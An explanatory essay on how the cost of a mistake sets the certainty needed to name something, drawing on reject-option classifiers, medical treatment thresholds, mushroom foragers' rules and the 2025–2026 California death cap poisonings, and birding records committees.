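# When Experts Are Sure Enough to Name What They See, and What This Teaches About When AI Should Decline to Answer

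## How the cost of a mistake sets the certainty needed to act

Identification means naming something, such as the species of a mushroom, the disease behind a shadow on an X-ray, or the person who left a fingerprint. The evidence is often incomplete, so anyone who does this regularly has to decide how sure they must be before giving a name. Engineers study this problem as the "reject option", physicians study it as the "threshold approach", and lawyers argue over it as the standard of proof. It also arises for AI systems, since an image classifier returns its best guess for every photograph, good or bad, unless its developers give it a way to decline.

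Suppose a forager finds a mushroom and thinks it belongs to a good edible species. The forager can *commit*, giving a definite identification that someone (here, the cook) may act on, or *abstain*, withholding a definite answer by saying "I don't know" or naming only the genus. The forager can also gather more evidence before deciding, for instance by digging out the base of the stem or asking someone who knows the group better. The border between committing and abstaining is not always sharp. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of abstention in language models, describes a spectrum that includes half-answers such as declining and then offering a guess. Naming the genus falls on that spectrum, but it counts as abstaining because a cook cannot safely act on a genus.

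### From costs to a threshold

Suppose the forager's probability of being right is *p*. A right answer gains *G*, a wrong one costs *C*, and abstaining counts as zero. On average, committing is then worth

*p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *C*.

The forager should commit when this is greater than zero, that is, when *pG* is greater than *C* − *pC*. Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*C* + *G*) > *C*, and dividing by *C* + *G* gives

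*p* > *C* / (*C* + *G*).

The right-hand side is the *certainty threshold*, the lowest probability of being right at which a person or system commits. At exactly this probability, committing and abstaining are worth the same. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *C* to *G*, so we can set *G* to 1 and call *C* the *cost ratio*, which is the loss from a wrong commitment divided by the gain from a right one, with abstaining counted as zero.

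| Cost ratio | Certainty threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |
| 999 | 99.9% |

The table can also be read from right to left. A threshold *t* implies a cost ratio of *t*/(1 − *t*), so someone who insists on 99.9% certainty is treating the harm of a wrong name as 999 times the benefit of a right one. No finite cost ratio gives 100%. The best-known historical example is William Blackstone's eighteenth-century maxim in criminal law that it is better to acquit ten guilty people than to convict one innocent person. A ratio of ten to one gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%. Dhami, Lundrigan and Mueller-Johnson report in *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt* that legal theorists accordingly equate proof beyond reasonable doubt with about 90% certainty.

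Thresholds can also fall well below one half. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. The thresholds differ because malaria kills quickly and chemotherapy is toxic. The 2% threshold at which radiologists recommend a biopsy is low for a reason similar to malaria's. In such cases, to "commit" is to act as if the disease were present, even though the doctor may well believe that it probably is not.

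The rule for rejecting uncertain cases goes back to C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation who worked on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, assigned weights in advance to the consequences of each decision and looked for the system with the lowest expected risk. A second paper, in 1970, gave the rule the form that now bears Chow's name. A right answer carries no penalty, a wrong one carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a penalty of *c*, so the machine answers only when its probability of being right exceeds 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example of *c* = 0.2, where the machine answers above 0.8. This is the forager's formula with the zero in a different place. Compared with rejecting, a right answer gains 0.2 and a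 wrong one loses 0.8, so the threshold is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 0.8. The same paper points out that the decision is the same whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. It is enough to know which side of the threshold the probability is on, which helps human experts, who rarely have an exact figure in mind.

It is often hard to weigh one mistake against another, since a missed supper and a failed liver have no common unit. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, analyse two methods that don't require this comparison. One sets the highest acceptable error rate among the answers given and then answers as many cases as possible. The other sets the share of cases to answer and then makes as few errors as possible. They prove that both lead to the same strategy as Chow's method, which assigns explicit losses to mistakes. The strategy is to answer the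 cases whose expected loss falls below a threshold and reject the rest. So people who set only a target error rate are still using a threshold that some set of losses would justify.

### What the thing is if the name is wrong

Some misidentifications of mushrooms do far more harm than others, but the simple formula treats them all as equally bad. Mistaking one edible bolete (a fleshy mushroom with pores under the cap instead of gills) for another only makes a notebook entry wrong, while mistaking a death cap for an edible species can kill. *FungiTastic* (2024), a benchmark for software that identifies fungi from photographs, includes a score that accounts for this difference. The penalty is 100 for calling a poisonous species edible, 1 for calling an edible species poisonous, and zero for confusing two species that are both edible or both poisonous. The score has no option to abstain. Under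 it, software should name an edible species only if the probability that the mushroom is edible exceeds 100/101, or about 99%. The 100 is a competition rule, not a measurement of harm, and anyone who thinks a poisoning is more than 100 times as bad as wasting an edible mushroom should use a larger number.

Two foragers can therefore be equally sure of a name and rightly do different things. Suppose both are 95% sure, and being right is worth 1. For the first forager, the other 5% is all edible lookalikes, and a mix-up costs 1, so committing to the name is worth 0.95 − 0.05, or +0.90. For the second, 4% is edible lookalikes and 1% is death cap, which costs 999, so committing is worth 0.95 − 0.04 − 9.99, or about −9.1. The general rule replaces the single term (1 − *p*) × *C* with a sum over everything the thing might be, multiplying each possibility's probability by its cost. Chow's 1970 paper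 covered only errors of equal cost, and as Franc and colleagues note, later work extended the rule to any table of losses. A single threshold for certainty about the name is safe only if the experts set it for the worst lookalike that is at all likely.

### What happens if nobody answers

Counting abstention as zero is a convention that can mislead, because declining to answer has its own consequences. If abstaining brings a loss of *A*, the forager's inequality becomes *p* > (*C* − *A*)/(*C* + *G*). With a gain of 1 for a correct answer and a loss of 9 for a wrong one, the threshold is 90% when abstaining loses nothing and 80% when it loses 1. If abstaining hands the case to a better judge, it has a positive value, and a value of 0.5 raises the threshold to 95%. If that judge is free, instant and never wrong, the threshold reaches 100% and the forager should always ask. The original formula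 still holds if gains and losses are measured relative to the outcome of abstaining.

In medicine, the harm of not acting also depends on the truth, because withholding treatment harms only patients who are sick. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives the version of the threshold that doctors use. It is again *C*/(*C* + *G*), where *C* is the harm of treating a healthy person and *G* is the benefit of treating a sick one. The threshold is lower for patients in worse condition because they benefit more from treatment.

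When a further test is available, the single threshold for acting is replaced by two, which the physicians Pauker and Kassirer derived in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Below the "testing" threshold the doctor withholds treatment without testing, and above the "test-treatment" threshold the doctor treats without testing. The doctor tests only between the two, where the result can change the decision. This range can be wide. Suppose that treating a patient who doesn't have the condition is nine times as harmful as failing to treat one who does, so that without a test the doctor should treat only above 90% certainty. Suppose also that a harmless, free test is right nine times in ten, whether or not the condition is present. A positive result would raise a 50% probability to 90%, and a negative result would lower a 98.8% probability to 90%. The test is therefore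 worth doing anywhere from 50% to 98.8%, and a doctor who would have treated at 92% without a test should run it first. If the test is expensive or dangerous, the lower threshold rises and the upper one falls.

### Reported confidence and real certainty

Everything so far assumes that *p* is the true probability of being right. In practice, people and machines report how confident they are, and a threshold on reported confidence works only under two conditions.

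For a confidence threshold to work, confidence must be *calibrated*, meaning that it matches how often the answers given at that confidence are right. A calibrated forager is right about nine in ten of the identifications made with 90% confidence. Confidence must also tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which calibration does not guarantee. Someone who is right 80% of the time and says "80%" about every mushroom is perfectly calibrated, but a 90% threshold rejects all of that person's answers, and a 75% threshold accepts them all, including the mistakes.

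Two quantities describe what a threshold does: *coverage*, the share of cases in which a person or system commits to an identification, and *selective risk*, the error rate among those cases. Calculating selective risk requires *ground truth*, the correct identification established independently of the judgement under test. Here are ten invented identifications, in order of reported confidence.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
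|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 99% | 97% | 95% | 93% | 91% | 84% | 78% | 72% | 61% | 55% |
| Right? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

A threshold of 70% allows answers to items 1 to 8. Coverage is 80%, and two of the eight answers are wrong, so selective risk is 25%. A threshold of 90% allows answers only to items 1 to 5, which gives a coverage of 50% and a selective risk of 20%. The stricter threshold lowers selective risk by only five percentage points but loses three of the eight answers.

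At a cost ratio of 9, the correct threshold is 90%. The five answers earn four points and lose nine, for a total of −5, which is worse than the zero for not answering at all. The loss comes from overconfidence rather than from the formula. The five answers have an average confidence of 95%, but only 80% of them are right, so a reported confidence of 90% overstates the chance of being right. (Ten items are far too few to establish this about a real forager.) Rescaling the confidences downwards so that only the first three items stayed above 90% would bring the total to +3, at a coverage of 30%.

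Rescaling confidence cannot correct a wrong ordering. Item 4 is wrong but ranks above four right answers, so any rescaling that keeps the order and admits item 5 must also admit item 4. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) makes this argument in general, comparing a system with an ideal one that ranks all its right answers above all its wrong ones. In the ten-item example, the ideal would reach 70% coverage with no errors. On a standard set of small photographs, the usual method of rescaling confidence improved calibration but left the distance to the ideal largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which reorders the cases, reduced that distance the most. *COVER* (2026), on software that scores stages of sleep, goes as far as saying that selective performance depends on ordering "rather than calibration". That is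 correct for someone who fixes the coverage in advance, for example by accepting the top half of the list. Someone who uses costs to set a line of 90% also needs calibration, because without it they cannot tell where on the list that line falls.

In real systems, some confidence measures can rank answers much better than others. *ShiftGuard* (2026) compares several ways of ranking the same classifier's 10,000 answers, 708 of them wrong. The 5,000 most trusted answers included 8 errors when ranked by how widely the model spread its probability over the possible labels, and 48 when ranked by how far each image lay from familiar examples. For language models, *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) finds that the relation between confidence and accuracy ranges from useful to inverted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 92.7% of all items and on 98.7%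 of the 30% it was most confident about. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy hardly changed with its confidence. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 85.3% on all items to 11.3% on its most confident tenth, so a strict threshold would have selected mostly errors. These are not the newest models, but the differences among them are a reason to check how well each system's confidence ranks its answers before setting a threshold.

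Even a good record may not carry over to new conditions. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases on which someone learned or tested their confidence and the cases they later meet, as when a forager moves to another continent. Rabanser and Papernot corrupted photographs by increasing amounts, and also tested systems on cancer-detection images from a different hospital system than the training images. As the shift grew, the systems fell further below the ideal and no longer abstained mainly on the hard cases. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's single-threshold rule is no longer the best choice when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for separate classes.

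### The threshold people state and the one they apply

Most practices have a *stated norm*, a rule put into words, such as the foragers' "be 100% certain". The *operative threshold* is the certainty people actually require before they act, which an observer has to infer from their decisions and errors. The two can differ widely, and people may not even agree on what number the stated norm means. *Legal Standards by the Numbers* (Seltzer, Canan and colleagues, 2016) describes judges who put a percentage on "beyond a reasonable doubt". Roughly a third said 100%, a third 90% or 95%, and a third 80%. By the formula, those answers imply cost ratios from 4 (for 80%) to infinity (for 100%).

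Tuberculosis treatment is the best-documented case of a gap between the certainty people say they need and the certainty implied by the harms of a mistake. According to de Rooij and colleagues, most physicians say they would not treat if the probability of tuberculosis were below 20% to 50%, while calculations from the harms of the disease and the drugs put the threshold at around 2% to 3%. Regret may explain some of the gap, because doctors may feel worse about a death their treatment caused than about one they failed to prevent. In a Rwandan study with 28 participants, adding cost and regret to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, far below the 52.5% that participants gave by intuition. In a larger South Asian study, the same addition slightly lowered the threshold. So regret explains at most part of the gap, and nobody has shown whether the consequences are weighed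 wrongly by the doctors or in the calculations.

Asking people for their threshold is a weak method. Boland and Lehmann (2010) start from the finding that physicians estimate probabilities poorly, and in *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* they derive the thresholds from the treatments physicians recommend. Other researchers vary the details of invented patients to find the point at which the decision changes. In *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza*, clinicians began to test at a probability of about 24% and to treat at about 63%. For tuberculosis in people with HIV, the same approach gave a treatment threshold of 79.6% for a stable hospital patient and 3.4% for an unstable one, so one stated number could not have described both. Decisions about invented patients have no real consequences,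 however, so thresholds from real decisions are better evidence where they exist.

In real decisions, it is hard to infer caution from a pattern of errors, because errors also reflect skill. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied how radiologists diagnose pneumonia. Their model suggests that radiologists regard a missed case as worse than a false alarm, and that the less skilled among them sensibly respond by setting a lower threshold for diagnosis. They estimate that differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions. Someone who looked only at how often each radiologist diagnosed pneumonia would have attributed all of the variation to differences in caution.

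## Mushroom foragers and the rule of complete certainty

Mushroom clubs teach foragers to eat only mushrooms they have identified with complete certainty. In *Collecting and Eating Wild Mushrooms*, the Cascade Mycological Society in Oregon tells foragers to identify everything they eat "with 100% confidence". The Wisconsin Mycological Society writes "Be 100% sure" in *Avoiding Mistakes*. Other organisations leave out the number. The Bay Area Mycological Society, in *The Mycophagist's Ten Commandments* (a mycophagist eats fungi), a list from a 1992 field guide, allows only mushrooms "positively identified as edible". The Oregon Poison Center (2024) wants them "identified with certainty". Several societies add the rhyme "when in doubt, throw it out", which the Los Angeles Mycological Society, in *Identifying Mushrooms*, calls the first rule for people who eat wild mushrooms.

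These wordings differ slightly. A careless person can quickly feel "100% sure." Elsewhere the Bay Area Mycological Society says that a forager who can't verify every identifying characteristic should not eat the mushroom, and a second person could check whether the forager has met that standard. The North American Mycological Association, in *Wild Mushroom Safety*, asks for much more certainty from someone who wants to eat a mushroom than from someone who only wants to name it. This fits the argument that the certainty required should depend on how much harm a mistake could do.

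Poison centres tend to be stricter. The National Capital Poison Center, in *Mushroom poisoning*, tells people never to eat a wild mushroom unless an expert has identified it. The Washington Poison Center, in *A Mushroom PSA from our Fun-Guys and Gals*, advises everyone except experts to avoid wild mushrooms. The Illinois Poison Center, in *Mushrooms*, tells anyone thinking of gathering a meal "don't do it", even though it says less than 0.1% of species are known to be toxic.

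### Who has to be certain

The mushroom societies say the person who eats a mushroom must be certain what it is. The Wisconsin Mycological Society tells eaters to take responsibility for what they eat and not to accept someone else's word blindly. It holds advisers to the same standard of 100% certainty and expects them to make it clear when they are only guessing. Even when a friend is confident, then, the eater has to be able to follow the identification.

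Shoreline Area News' *Mushroom Season* (2025) describes a case from the Washington Poison Center that shows why. A mother foraged for matsutake, a prized edible species, with a friend who said he was very experienced. One of the mushrooms was smaller than the others, but they put it in the soup anyway. A couple of hours after eating the soup, all four family members had profuse vomiting and diarrhoea that lasted a couple of days. The centre's staff suspect the smaller mushroom was *Amanita smithiana*, a toxic species. The family relied on the friend's claim to be experienced and did not act on the one visible reason for doubt, the mushroom's size.

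Many people who eat wild mushrooms never see them whole, because a parent or host has already prepared them. The California Department of Public Health, in *Poisonous Wild Mushrooms*, therefore advises people to avoid wild mushrooms picked by friends or relatives. Under the societies' norm, a dinner guest who can't identify the mushrooms should also decline them, though understandably few would.

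### Why 100% can't mean 100%

No forager can be completely certain, so anyone who followed the rule literally would never eat a wild mushroom. Foragers infer a mushroom's identity from features that vary with age and weather, and they can misremember a feature or put the wrong specimen in the basket.

The rule of complete certainty might stand for a threshold just short of 100%. Suppose a forager considers a fatal mistake a million times as bad as a good meal is good, and every wrong name is fatal. The forager would then eat only when the chance of a wrong name was below 1 in 1,000,001, which means being about 99.9999% certain.

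Most wrong names aren't fatal, though. Suppose one misidentification in a hundred is deadly and the others do neither harm nor good. The average harm from a wrong name is then equivalent to losing 10,000 meals, and the threshold falls to 10,000/10,001, or about 99.99%. (Counting an upset stomach in each of the other ninety-nine cases as a loss of ten meals raises the average only to about 10,010.) The forager can now accept a chance of being wrong about the name that is a hundred times as high, but the acceptable chance of eating something deadly is still about one in a million.

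One in a hundred is close to the share of deadly species. Stuart, a past president of a mushroom club in western Pennsylvania, cites estimates that 50 to 100 of the roughly 10,000 recognised species in North America are potentially lethal. But foragers don't pick species at random, so the threshold depends on the share of their likely mistakes that would be deadly. That share could be far higher for someone collecting pale mushrooms under Californian oaks in a wet December. If it is half, the threshold goes back up to 99.9998%.

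Experience can't confirm that a forager meets thresholds like these. Someone who eats wild mushrooms fifty times a year for forty years makes 2,000 identifications. With a true error rate of 1 in 670, that person would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes. A lifetime without mistakes is therefore weak evidence of 99.99% certainty, and much weaker evidence of 99.9999%.

The norm makes more sense as a way to stop foragers from weighing their doubts against the meal. A forager with a full basket and guests on the way is badly placed to judge whether 97% certainty is good enough, because they want the meal. Under the rule, any doubt the forager can name rules out eating the mushroom. The University of Kentucky advises foragers that a questionable mushroom isn't worth the possible consequences or the worry, because shops sell delicious ones. In terms of the formula, the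 gain is small because a safe substitute is cheap.

### What foragers are supposed to check

The norm also requires foragers to follow a procedure, which probably provides most of the protection. They start with the dangerous lookalikes. The Cascade Mycological Society tells foragers to learn which toxic species resemble the edible one they want, and not to rely on photographs or drawings alone. Checking only that a mushroom fits the description of an edible species could miss a death cap, which can fit loose descriptions of several.

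The Wisconsin Mycological Society advises people who can't yet separate the lookalikes to be cautious about whole groups of mushrooms. It warns about white caps and white gills, a ring on the stalk, and a stem that grows out of a cup or has an enlarged base. It also says to avoid little brown mushrooms, because non-professionals can rarely identify the species. A death cap has white gills, a ring and a cup, but so do some good edible mushrooms. A beginner who follows the list will throw those away too, accepting low coverage in return for lower risk. The societies reject folk tests. Stuart lists several, such as boiling the mushrooms with a silver spoon or trusting a mushroom that insects have eaten, and says they have no validity.

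The forager next examines the specimen itself. The North American Mycological Association lists cap and stem structure, gills or pores, colour changes, habitat, the material the mushroom grows on and spore characteristics, and adds that difficult cases may need a microscope or DNA sequencing. Some of these features take effort to see. The cup of a death cap often sits below the soil, so a forager who cuts the stem leaves the best warning sign in the ground. To examine the spores, a forager leaves a fresh cap on paper for up to a day to make a print. *How El Nino Could Trigger Poisonous Mushroom Surge* (Robinson, 2026) names field and meadow mushrooms among the species that people confuse with California's deadly ones. Field and meadow mushrooms drop dark brown spores and death caps drop white ones, so a print can distinguish them even when their caps look alike.

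Several checks are better than one only if they don't all fail together. If each of three checks missed one death cap in twenty, and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss only 1 in 8,000. If all three failed for the same reason, such as the mushroom being too young to have opened, they would catch few more death caps than one check alone. Foragers also need to repeat the checks for every specimen. The Bay Area Mycological Society warns that even experienced hunters make mistakes when they fill their baskets too quickly.

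An expert who examines the specimen may catch what the forager overlooked. The Oregon Poison Center recommends learning in the field from local experts and warns against relying only on guidebooks or online forums. The expert needs the mushroom itself, because the North American Mycological Association says a single photograph is never enough to identify a mushroom. This is also a reason for caution about apps and chat models that name mushrooms from pictures.

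### What a small first portion is for

Most of the lists end with a trial tasting. The Cascade Mycological Society recommends eating no more than two teaspoons of a new species, cooked, and then waiting 24 hours. The Bay Area Mycological Society recommends eating a small portion and trying no other new species for 48 hours. Both give allergies and individual sensitivity as the reason for the trial, and it is sensible for that purpose. Both also tell foragers to keep an uncooked specimen in the refrigerator so that an expert can identify it if someone falls ill.

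This can't serve as a test for poison in the deadliest species. Death caps and western destroying angels (*Amanita ocreata*) contain amatoxins, which stop liver cells from making protein. Cooking doesn't destroy these toxins. Craig Smollin, a medical director at the California Poison Control System, told the public radio station NSPR (2026) that no amount of death cap is safe and that a single bite could cause significant toxicity. In the 2025–2026 outbreak in California, a 34-year-old man ate half a mushroom. One blood marker of liver damage reached 8,575, compared with a normal maximum of 63, but he recovered. A 67-year-old man who already had end-stage kidney disease died after eating one large mushroom.

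Symptoms of death cap poisoning typically begin 6 to 24 hours after the meal and often fade within a day, but serious liver damage can still develop 48 to 96 hours after eating. A forager who feels well after a day may therefore still be in serious danger. Watson (2026), in *Four dead and three receive liver transplants after eating death cap mushrooms*, describes a couple in Salinas, both farmworkers, who ate mushrooms that looked like ones they used to gather in Oaxaca. The next day the husband was dizzy and tired but his wife, Laura Marcelino, felt fine, and they ate the mushrooms again in a soup. She spent five days in hospital, and he needed a liver transplant.

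### The California poisonings of 2025–2026

California normally sees fewer than five suspected amatoxin poisonings a year. *Amanita Species Mushroom Poisonings* (Brandecker, Hayman and colleagues, 2026) describes 39 between 18 November 2025 and 17 March 2026, after heavy November rain produced very large numbers of *Amanita* mushrooms. Thirty-two patients recovered, three received liver transplants and four died. It was the largest such outbreak ever reported in California and the largest in the United States for decades. A 2016 outbreak of 14 cases in the same region also led to three transplants.

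The mushrooms kept appearing well past their usual season, and people kept falling ill. The California Department of Public Health reported 12 further cases since mid-April in *CDPH Warns of Rising Illnesses from Ongoing Unseasonal Bloom* (2026). By 19 May, the state had counted 50 cases, with four deaths and at least four transplants. In late November, the department warned in *El Niño Rains Could Trigger Another Poisonous Wild Mushroom Surge* (2026) that a wet winter could bring the mushrooms back in large numbers.

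Many of the patients told investigators they had eaten mushrooms that resembled edible ones from other countries. One of the four who died, a man of 49, had eaten mushrooms similar to ones he knew from Mexico. El Tímpano (2026), a news organisation serving Latino and Mayan immigrants in the Bay Area, interviewed a woman from the Guatemalan highlands whom it calls M.G. Two days before Christmas, she found fleshy white mushrooms in a park in the Oakland hills and took them for the *piosh* that people gather back home. She cooked one for dinner. Her toddler tried a bite and spat it out. M.G., her husband and her teenage son all fell ill, and her husband, who had an undiagnosed liver condition, needed a transplant.

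This is a deadly case of distribution shift. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 100,000 mushrooms that match a familiar edible species is deadly near a forager's home village, but one in ten is deadly in the Oakland hills. Picking by that match alone would then be very safe near the village and extremely dangerous in Oakland, even though the mushrooms look the same and the forager feels just as sure. From years of safe meals, the forager would have learned that the match was enough, but could not have learned which features distinguish the edible species from a death cap if death caps didn't grow near the village.

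The societies had already warned of this danger. In its list, the Bay Area Mycological Society tells foragers never to assume that a mushroom found overseas is the edible species they know from home, and it attributes many serious poisonings to travellers and immigrants who made that assumption. The National Capital Poison Center gives the same warning about mushrooms found in other parts of the same country. The rule "When in doubt, throw it out" gives little help here, because it works only if the forager has doubts, and one who recognises a mushroom from childhood may have none. In 2026 the deadly species grew in counties where they had been uncommon, so a Californian who had picked safely in one wood for years could have made the same mistake.

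It is hard to say how far the outbreak reflects misplaced certainty, because Brandecker and colleagues don't report how confident anyone was. Hospital records would look the same for a patient who was certain but wrong, and so had followed the rule as worded, as for one who had broken it by eating mushrooms while only 80% sure of them. Some patients fit neither description. A homeless woman ate mushrooms from a bag she found on top of a garbage can, and several people ate what someone else had picked. Another patient ate them for lack of other food. A meal is worth more to someone that hungry, which lowers the certainty needed to justify eating it.

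The number of people who ate wild mushrooms safely that winter is also unknown, so nobody can work out the foragers' selective risk. Thirty-nine poisonings would be a rate of 1% among 3,900 eaters, but 0.01% among 390,000. The missing total also makes it hard to explain why, according to Watson, Spanish was the main language of more than 60% of the patients. Immigrants may have made more mistakes per mushroom, or they may have gathered more mushrooms to eat.

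Even the record of cases that doctors saw is incomplete. The investigators counted only people who went to hospital with liver injury, so they probably missed milder poisonings, and they missed every harmless misidentification. They know roughly how much the patient ate in only 14 of the 39 cases. Most of the diagnoses rest on the delayed symptoms and the liver damage, though mycologists identified the western destroying angels in five cases from patients' photographs, and a urine test confirmed amatoxin in the woman who ate from the bag.

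### Stop foraging, or learn to do it

California responded to the outbreak in January 2026 with the Department of Public Health's *Death Cap Mushrooms Linked to Three Deaths, Three Liver Transplants* (2026), which said that people should avoid all mushroom foraging because death caps are so easy to confuse with safe species. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that local mushroom experts objected to the message as narrow and fear-based. Debbie Viess, a co-founder of the Bay Area Mycological Society, told the station that it was much more important to steer people to places where they could educate themselves. The disagreement has outlasted the outbreak. In November 2026, Coryell's *Death caps in Mendocino County turn up in Ukiah neighborhoods, sightings show* reported that the poison control system was telling residents not to pick mushrooms, while the local mushroom club was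 telling them to learn first.

For someone with no training, the state is right. A foraged meal is worth little more than a shop-bought one, a mistake can destroy the liver or kill, and nobody can learn the identification procedure between reading a warning poster and cooking dinner. The state also can't tell which residents are competent, and it has some reason to doubt that competence is enough, because its officials say that even experienced foragers had difficulty with these species. Viess herself showed El Tímpano's reporter an edible mushroom whose cap colour closely matched that of an ageing destroying angel, and called it "tricky".

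The societies have the better case in the long run, because some people who forage for food or as part of their culture will continue, and a bare prohibition doesn't help them. The Fungi magazine survey of North American poisonings credits education, mushroom societies and good field guides with keeping deaths low. That is plausible, but the claim isn't based on a comparison of people with and without such education. The evidence for the state's approach is no better. Twelve people fell ill in the spring after repeated warnings, and nobody knows how many others the warnings kept from picking.

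Public health officials and foragers disagree less than their slogans suggest. The health department's May advisory to doctors, *Outbreak of Severe Illness and Deaths* (2026), urges people not to forage but tells those who do to rely on local experts. In Alameda County, public health staff held a free online class in Spanish, where a naturalist explained how to recognise the toxic species. Molly Chung, who manages a programme there, said they didn't want to take foraging away from people whose culture includes it.

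Either message can miss the people who most needed it in 2026. Foragers who are sure they have found *piosh* may not think that a warning about poisonous mushrooms applies to them, and may see no need for a course in something they learned as children. More specific information seems to have worked better. After hearing M.G.'s story, Crecencio Ramirez of Radio B'alam, a community station that broadcasts in the Mayan language Mam, showed his audience photographs of death caps beside the edible species they resemble. Several listeners told him that they had been about to cook what they now believed were death caps, and had thrown them away. No expert examined those mushrooms, so some listeners may have thrown away edible ones.

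## Birders and the committees that judge rare sightings

A birder's mistake usually does less harm than a forager's, which can put someone in hospital. Misidentifying a gull may embarrass the birder, send others on a wasted drive, and put a false entry into data that scientists use to map where birds live and when they migrate. Birders can therefore reasonably name birds with less certainty. For rare species, though, a committee of experienced birders later decides whether the record enters the official list for the state or country. Most of its members never saw the bird, so the committee usually knows less than the birder did and can be right to refuse a record even when the birder was justified in claiming it.

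### What a birder writes down

Many birders enter their sightings in eBird, an online database with more than two billion observations. *How eBird Vermont Checks Your Observations* (Massa, 2025) describes two ways to enter a bird without naming its species. A "spuh", from the abbreviation "sp.", gives only the genus or a wider group, such as "Empidonax sp." for one of several small flycatchers that look almost the same. A "slash" names the remaining candidates, as when someone hears but doesn't see a bird that could be a Golden-winged or Blue-winged Warbler. The birder can also enter nothing, but eBird encourages the partial entries because they let researchers tell an unidentified bird from no bird at all.

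In all of these, the birder declines to name a single species, but a partial entry is more useful to a researcher than a genus is to a cook. Suppose a birder gives one warbler a probability of 60%, a similar one 39%, and everything else 1%. At a threshold of 90%, the birder can't name either species, but can enter a slash, meaning the bird was one of the two, with 99% certainty.

Committees use the same device. In November 2024, a bean-goose, a visitor from Eurasia, turned up at Arcata in northern California, and observers reported it as a Taiga Bean-Goose. *The 50th Annual Report of the California Bird Records Committee* (Benson, Birch and Brady, 2026) explains that its size and long neck suggested a Taiga, but its deep-based bill fitted the Tundra Bean-Goose better. The committee rejected the record as a Taiga Bean-Goose, then accepted it as "Taiga/Tundra Bean-Goose".

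eBird doesn't ask for proof of most sightings. Volunteers set a filter for each county or group of counties, with the highest count they expect of each species at each time of year. A higher count, or any count of a species whose limit is zero, prompts the birder for comments and goes to a local reviewer. In Vermont, a Varied Thrush always triggers the filter, and so does a checklist with more than nine Veeries in the breeding season. Reviewers sometimes tighten the filters for events that attract beginners, many of whom report the uncommon Red-headed Woodpecker when they have seen the common Red-bellied. This is sensible, because the chance that a report is right depends on who makes it as well as on the bird.

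For the same reason, reviewers may hold birders they know to a lower standard for minor rarities, which Massa says can cause contention. If a reviewer asks for details and gets no reply within 14 days, the record becomes "unconfirmed". It disappears from the public data but stays on the birder's own list. In 10,000 Birds' *An Interview with Marie Hosch, an eBird Reviewer*, Hosch says that highly unlikely reports usually come from people relying on the identification app Merlin, which, like any such software, needs its own threshold for naming a bird. Others come from people who name a rare species without ruling out its common lookalike.

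### Why a rare bird needs more evidence

Observers in Britain can submit sightings through the BirdTrack scheme. The British Trust for Ornithology's *Rare & scarce birds* lists the questions that a description of a rarity should answer, including why the observer thought the bird was that species "and not something more common".

Suppose that a rare bird is 10,000 times less common than its lookalike at a certain place and season. Before anyone considers the details, the odds that a bird of this general appearance is the rare one are 1 to 10,000. The observer then reports details that would turn up 1,000 times as often if the bird were the rare species as if it were the common one. Multiplying the starting odds by the strength of the evidence gives

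1/10,000 × 1,000 = 1/10.

At odds of 1 to 10, the probability that the bird is the rare species is 1/11, or about 9%. If the two species had been equally common, the same details would have made that probability 99.9%.

To reach 90% certainty, the evidence would have to favour the rare bird by 90,000 to 1, and to reach 99%, by 990,000 to 1. A glimpse can't provide evidence that strong, but the strengths of separate pieces of evidence multiply. If the observer also recorded a call that is 100 times as likely from the rare bird, the combined strength would be 100,000 to 1 and the probability about 91%.

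As with a forager's checks, this works only if the two pieces of evidence don't go wrong for the same reason. An observer who settles on a name early may remember later details in a way that fits it. Northern Ireland's records committee, the NIRBC, guards against this by asking for a description based on notes from the time of the sighting, preferably written without consulting identification books. When an observer resubmits a record, the committee ignores sketches drawn weeks afterwards.

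California's committee takes rarity into account. In January 2024, an experienced observer briefly saw a Snowy Owl from a plane taxiing at Oakland airport. Few birds are easier to recognise, but according to Benson and colleagues, most members were uncomfortable with so brief an encounter in a winter when few of the owls had moved south. The closest known bird was in Washington state. The committee also rejected a report of a Black-billed Cuckoo, although the description fitted an adult of that species. The observation was brief, nearly all of California's records are of young birds in their first autumn, and the state had had no records since 2008.

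### How the committees vote

The written standards differ, and none gives a number. Northern Ireland requires evidence that establishes the identification "beyond reasonable doubt", a phrase that judges equate with very different percentages. The British Birds Rarities Committee's *Report on rare birds in Great Britain in 2023* (2024) generally includes only records the committee regards as certain and leaves out "probables". Cambridgeshire's county committee asks whether someone who didn't know the observer would think the claim far more likely to be right than wrong, and it varies the certainty it requires with the rarity of the species. The California Bird Records Committee's *Bylaws* leave the criteria to each voter.

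A committee might be stricter about rarer birds for two reasons. First, a rare bird needs stronger evidence to reach the same certainty, as in the example of the lookalikes, so a committee with a fixed threshold of 95% would already demand more evidence. Second, a wrong record does more harm when the species is rarer, which would justify raising the threshold itself, perhaps to 99%. Cambridgeshire's rule requires greater certainty for rarer birds, which goes further than the first reason alone would justify.

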